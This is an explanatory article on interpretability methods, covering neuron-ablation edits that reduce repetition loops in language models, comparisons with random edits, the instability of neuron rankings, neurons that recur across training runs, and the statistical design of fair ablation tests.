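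The number of prompts also limits what the overall result can show. Outputs from the same prompt tend to be similar, so the researchers resampled whole prompts to estimate the uncertainty. The overall reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 18.0, but the interval for each separate model included zero. All the held-out loops, before and after editing, occurred on the four reworded prompts. The two new requests caused none even in the unedited models, so they can't show whether the edits work on unfamiliar lists.

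### Comparing the edits with random ones

An edit can reduce loops just by disturbing the model. To test this, Lazaridis and colleagues made five random edits per model, each matching the selected edit in layers, operations and number of neurons or experts. The table gives the number of loops in 48 held-out outputs.

| Model and thinking mode | Unedited | Selected edit | Random edits: average (range) |
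|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, on | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) |
| E2B, off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) |
| E4B, on | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) |
| E4B, off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) |
| 31B, on | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) |
| 31B, off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) |
| 26B-A4B, on | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) |
| 26B-A4B, off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) |

The selected edit did better than all five random edits for E4B in both modes, for E2B without thinking and for the 31B model with thinking. In the 26B model, it did no better than switching off random experts. The comparison is not very informative for E2B with thinking or the 31B model without thinking, because the unedited models had no loops to remove.

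The result for the 31B model with thinking shows why the unedited model is not a sufficient baseline. Zeroing 1,062 random neurons reduced the loops from 13 to 8.4 on average, nearly half the reduction from the selected edit. The choice of neurons still mattered, but comparing only with the unedited model would have overstated its effect.

Five random edits are too few for a strong statistical test. If the selected neurons were no different from random ones, their edit would have a one-in-six chance of ranking first among the six edits. E4B is the most convincing case because the gap was large in both modes.

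### Rankings that change from run to run

The researchers repeated the gradient ranking on six looping outputs each from E4B and the 31B model. For pairs of outputs from the same prompt, the average correlation between the two neuron rankings was only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in the 31B model. The top-100 lists overlapped by 10% and 21%, respectively. Each layer has more than 10,000 neurons, so random lists would overlap by about 1% or less, which means the rankings contain some information. But a single ranking is unreliable, because the next output would give a mostly different list.

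The layer test was no more stable. In all 12 of these outputs, the layer with the strongest effect differed from the one the researchers had chosen to edit. Support for the final edits therefore comes from the tests on complete answers, not from the rankings.

In the 31B model, the neurons that needed zeroing also varied by prompt. Zeroing only neurons that ranked highly for both *Firefly* and *The Wire*, two television series, left 9 to 11 of the original 13 loops in the thinking-mode search data. Zeroing the top 1,000 for *Firefly* and the top 100 for *The Wire* eliminated all 13. But the shared sets contained only 10 to 33 neurons, so some of the difference may come from the number of neurons zeroed.

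The results of other searches also vary with the random seed and the choice of analysis. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on protein sequences, repeated its search with five random seeds. In the model ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads found in at least one run appeared in four or more, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared pairs of reasonable analyses of the same behaviour. They disagreed about the main group of layers in 27% of comparisons, against 38% for random circuits of the same size.

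### Consistent within a task, specific to a task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* separates two questions about generalisation: whether the same neurons matter across examples of a task, and whether they matter more for that task than for others. For each of 1,000 examples, the researchers listed the 10% of neurons with the highest scores. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the lists made up only about 4% of a typical list. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 89% or 78%, depending on the scoring method.

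The recurring neurons were much more specific to their task, though. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's set. For heads and MLP blocks, the gap was only 0.7 to 5.4 points, largely because different tasks shared most of the same MLP blocks. Searching for whole components thus finds parts that are necessary for almost everything the model does. The neurons found by searching are more specialised, but they account for little of the model's behaviour on any one example.

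The Mary-and-John task was an exception because removing its recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. The two scoring methods also selected mostly different neurons. Their sets had an average overlap of 0.16, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in at least one set. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with that overlap would share about 276.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar specificity in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In all four domains it tested, removing a domain's own neurons reduced accuracy in that domain more than removing another domain's neurons did. The result held for zero, mean and counterfactual ablation.

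### Neurons that recur across training runs

A neuron's layer and index don't identify the same neuron in another model, even one with the same architecture and training data. To test whether training produces the same neurons again, one has to match them by what they do. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations of every neuron in five GPT-2 models, trained from different random seeds, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most highly with its own.

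With so many candidates, the highest correlation can be large by chance. As a baseline, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. Each entry of the result is a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. If a neuron matches these mixtures as well as it matches real neurons, it has no distinct counterpart. The score is

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a mixture)

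A neuron with a best match of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.20 in every copy would score the difference, 0.55, just above the 0.5 threshold. In GPT-2 Medium, 1.23% of neurons scored above the threshold, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. The matches were fairly even across copies, so a neuron that recurred in one usually recurred in the others. Many recurring neurons responded to something simple, such as a particular word, a comma just before the current token, or a position in the text. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one recurring neuron responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

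These percentages depend heavily on the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge has no principled value. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to GPT-2 Small three quarters of the way through training and counted 11.3% of neurons as shared with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons shared at one checkpoint were still shared at the next.

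Nandan and colleagues also zeroed the shared neurons and report that this changed the predictions much more than zeroing all the others. This is hard to believe if taken literally, because the others make up about 94% of the MLP neurons, and zeroing them would remove nearly everything the MLP blocks compute. The control may have used a smaller sample of them. A fair control would also match the shared neurons in weight norm, which tends to be larger for recurring neurons.

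Larger models seem to share more neurons in total but a smaller fraction. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared models from different families, including Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, with up to 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches followed

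matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many matches, but the share would fall by nearly 80%. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend.

All three studies match neurons by their activations, which shows that two neurons respond to the same text but not that they have the same effect. Someone who finds an influential neuron in one training run could use this method to locate its counterpart in another, but would still need to ablate the counterpart to measure its effect.

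### Responding to something without controlling it

A neuron can carry information that the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in multilingual BERT. Their "neurons" were the 768 entries of a word's vector after a layer, not MLP neurons. They compared several rankings of these entries and found that the ranking whose top few entries best predicted a property was not the best for changing that property in the model's output.

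In most cases, 200 to 400 of the 768 entries could be zeroed without affecting the model's error rate. Shifting entries towards their average for another value of the property had a much larger effect. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing 50 entries caused errors on 1% of words and never changed only the gender. Shifting the same 50 caused errors on 49% of words, and on 37% of words the model produced the right word with the wrong gender. But the shifts were up to eight times the difference between the two averages. These entries can therefore control gender under an extreme change, but this is weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary text.

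Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, reports a more striking mismatch in GPT-2 Medium. He compared neuron activations on Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" with those on an imitation by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 differed significantly at p < 0.05. He then zeroed 50 of the most discriminating neurons in layer 21 while the model generated text. A score for literary style rose from 0.793 to 0.997 instead of falling.

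The count of 27,122 is far above the roughly 1,600 false positives expected by chance, but it does not mean that most of these neurons are related to style. The two texts also differ in vocabulary and content, which could affate almost any neuron. In addition, the test treats overlapping chunks of text as independent. A 14,000-word story would yield only about 50 chunks of the stated length and overlap, but the paper lists 156.

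The ablation result is also weak. It rests on three prompts and a score based on short words, sentence length and commas, and text can score well without being good prose. Removing one neuron lowered the score by 13%, removing five lowered it by 8%, and removing ten raised it by 11%. These changes could be sampling noise, and the paper reports no ablation of random neurons to rule that out. It also gives the largest effect size as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. The study illustrates why a difference in activation needs a causal test, but it does not establish that these neurons suppress literary style.

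### Designing a fair test

#### Matching random neurons

Random neurons used for comparison should come from the candidate's layer and have a similar output norm and typical activation on the test prompts. The random edits to Gemma 4 matched the layer but not the norm, so they could not rule out that any neurons with equally large weights would have worked.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies small sets of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with large weight norms hurt performance but did not reproduce the collapse. Removing random neurons from the same layers and weight matrices did much less damage than removing the keystone neurons.

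One random set is not enough to estimate the typical effect of random ablation. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which ablates attention heads, one random set in Pythia-1B raised the measured score from 4% to 36%. Eight further sets gave an average of 8%, with a range from 0.65% to 28%, so relying on the first set alone would have led to a large overestimate.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared removing the neurons it had linked to a concept with removing up to 320 random sets of the same size. A few random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily, so removing those sets caused unusually large losses. The study tested 16 concepts at three points in training. Removing the linked neurons did more damage than removing any of the random sets for 2 concepts at the earliest point and for 8 at each of the later two.

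#### Correcting for the size of the search

With 320 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, or 0.0031. Correcting for the 16 concepts multiplies it by 16 to give 0.0498, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Correcting the same way for all 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 Medium would require a p-value below about 0.0000005, which would take nearly two million random sets per neuron.

Splitting the data is far easier. A researcher can search all the neurons on one set of prompts, pick ten, and test only those on new prompts. The multiple-comparisons correction then needs to cover ten tests instead of 98,304, provided that the new prompts weren't used to pick the neurons.

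The split also gives a less biased estimate of the effect. Suppose none of the 98,304 neurons had any effect, and each measurement had independent, normally distributed noise. The largest measured effect would still be about 4.4 standard errors above zero, but the same neuron's measured effect on new data would average zero.

For searches based on correlation, it also helps to repeat the analysis on a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this with an untrained BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, some activation patterns correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, although the network had learned nothing.

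#### Looking for side effects

An edit that fixes one behaviour may damage another. Lazaridis and colleagues ran three benchmarks that they had not used to choose the edits, with 500 questions each. Scores changed by −3.4 to +4.0 percentage points, and none of the 12 changes was statistically significant. But the confidence intervals extended about 4 to 6 points on each side, so the tests could have missed a moderate decline. The two-neuron edit in E2B visibly harmed output on the held-out list prompts, where the model left out more items and stopped naturally less often.

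The researchers also tested longer outputs, giving the 31B model 4,096 or 8,192 tokens for the three prompts most prone to loops, with thinking on. The edit reduced detected loops from 26 to 12 of 48 outputs, but natural endings also fell, from 16 to 10. Outputs that ran out of tokens without an exact repetition rose from 6 to 26, often because the model kept correcting itself. On the constellations prompt with 4,096 tokens, the unedited model completed the list for five of eight seeds, and the edited model for only one.
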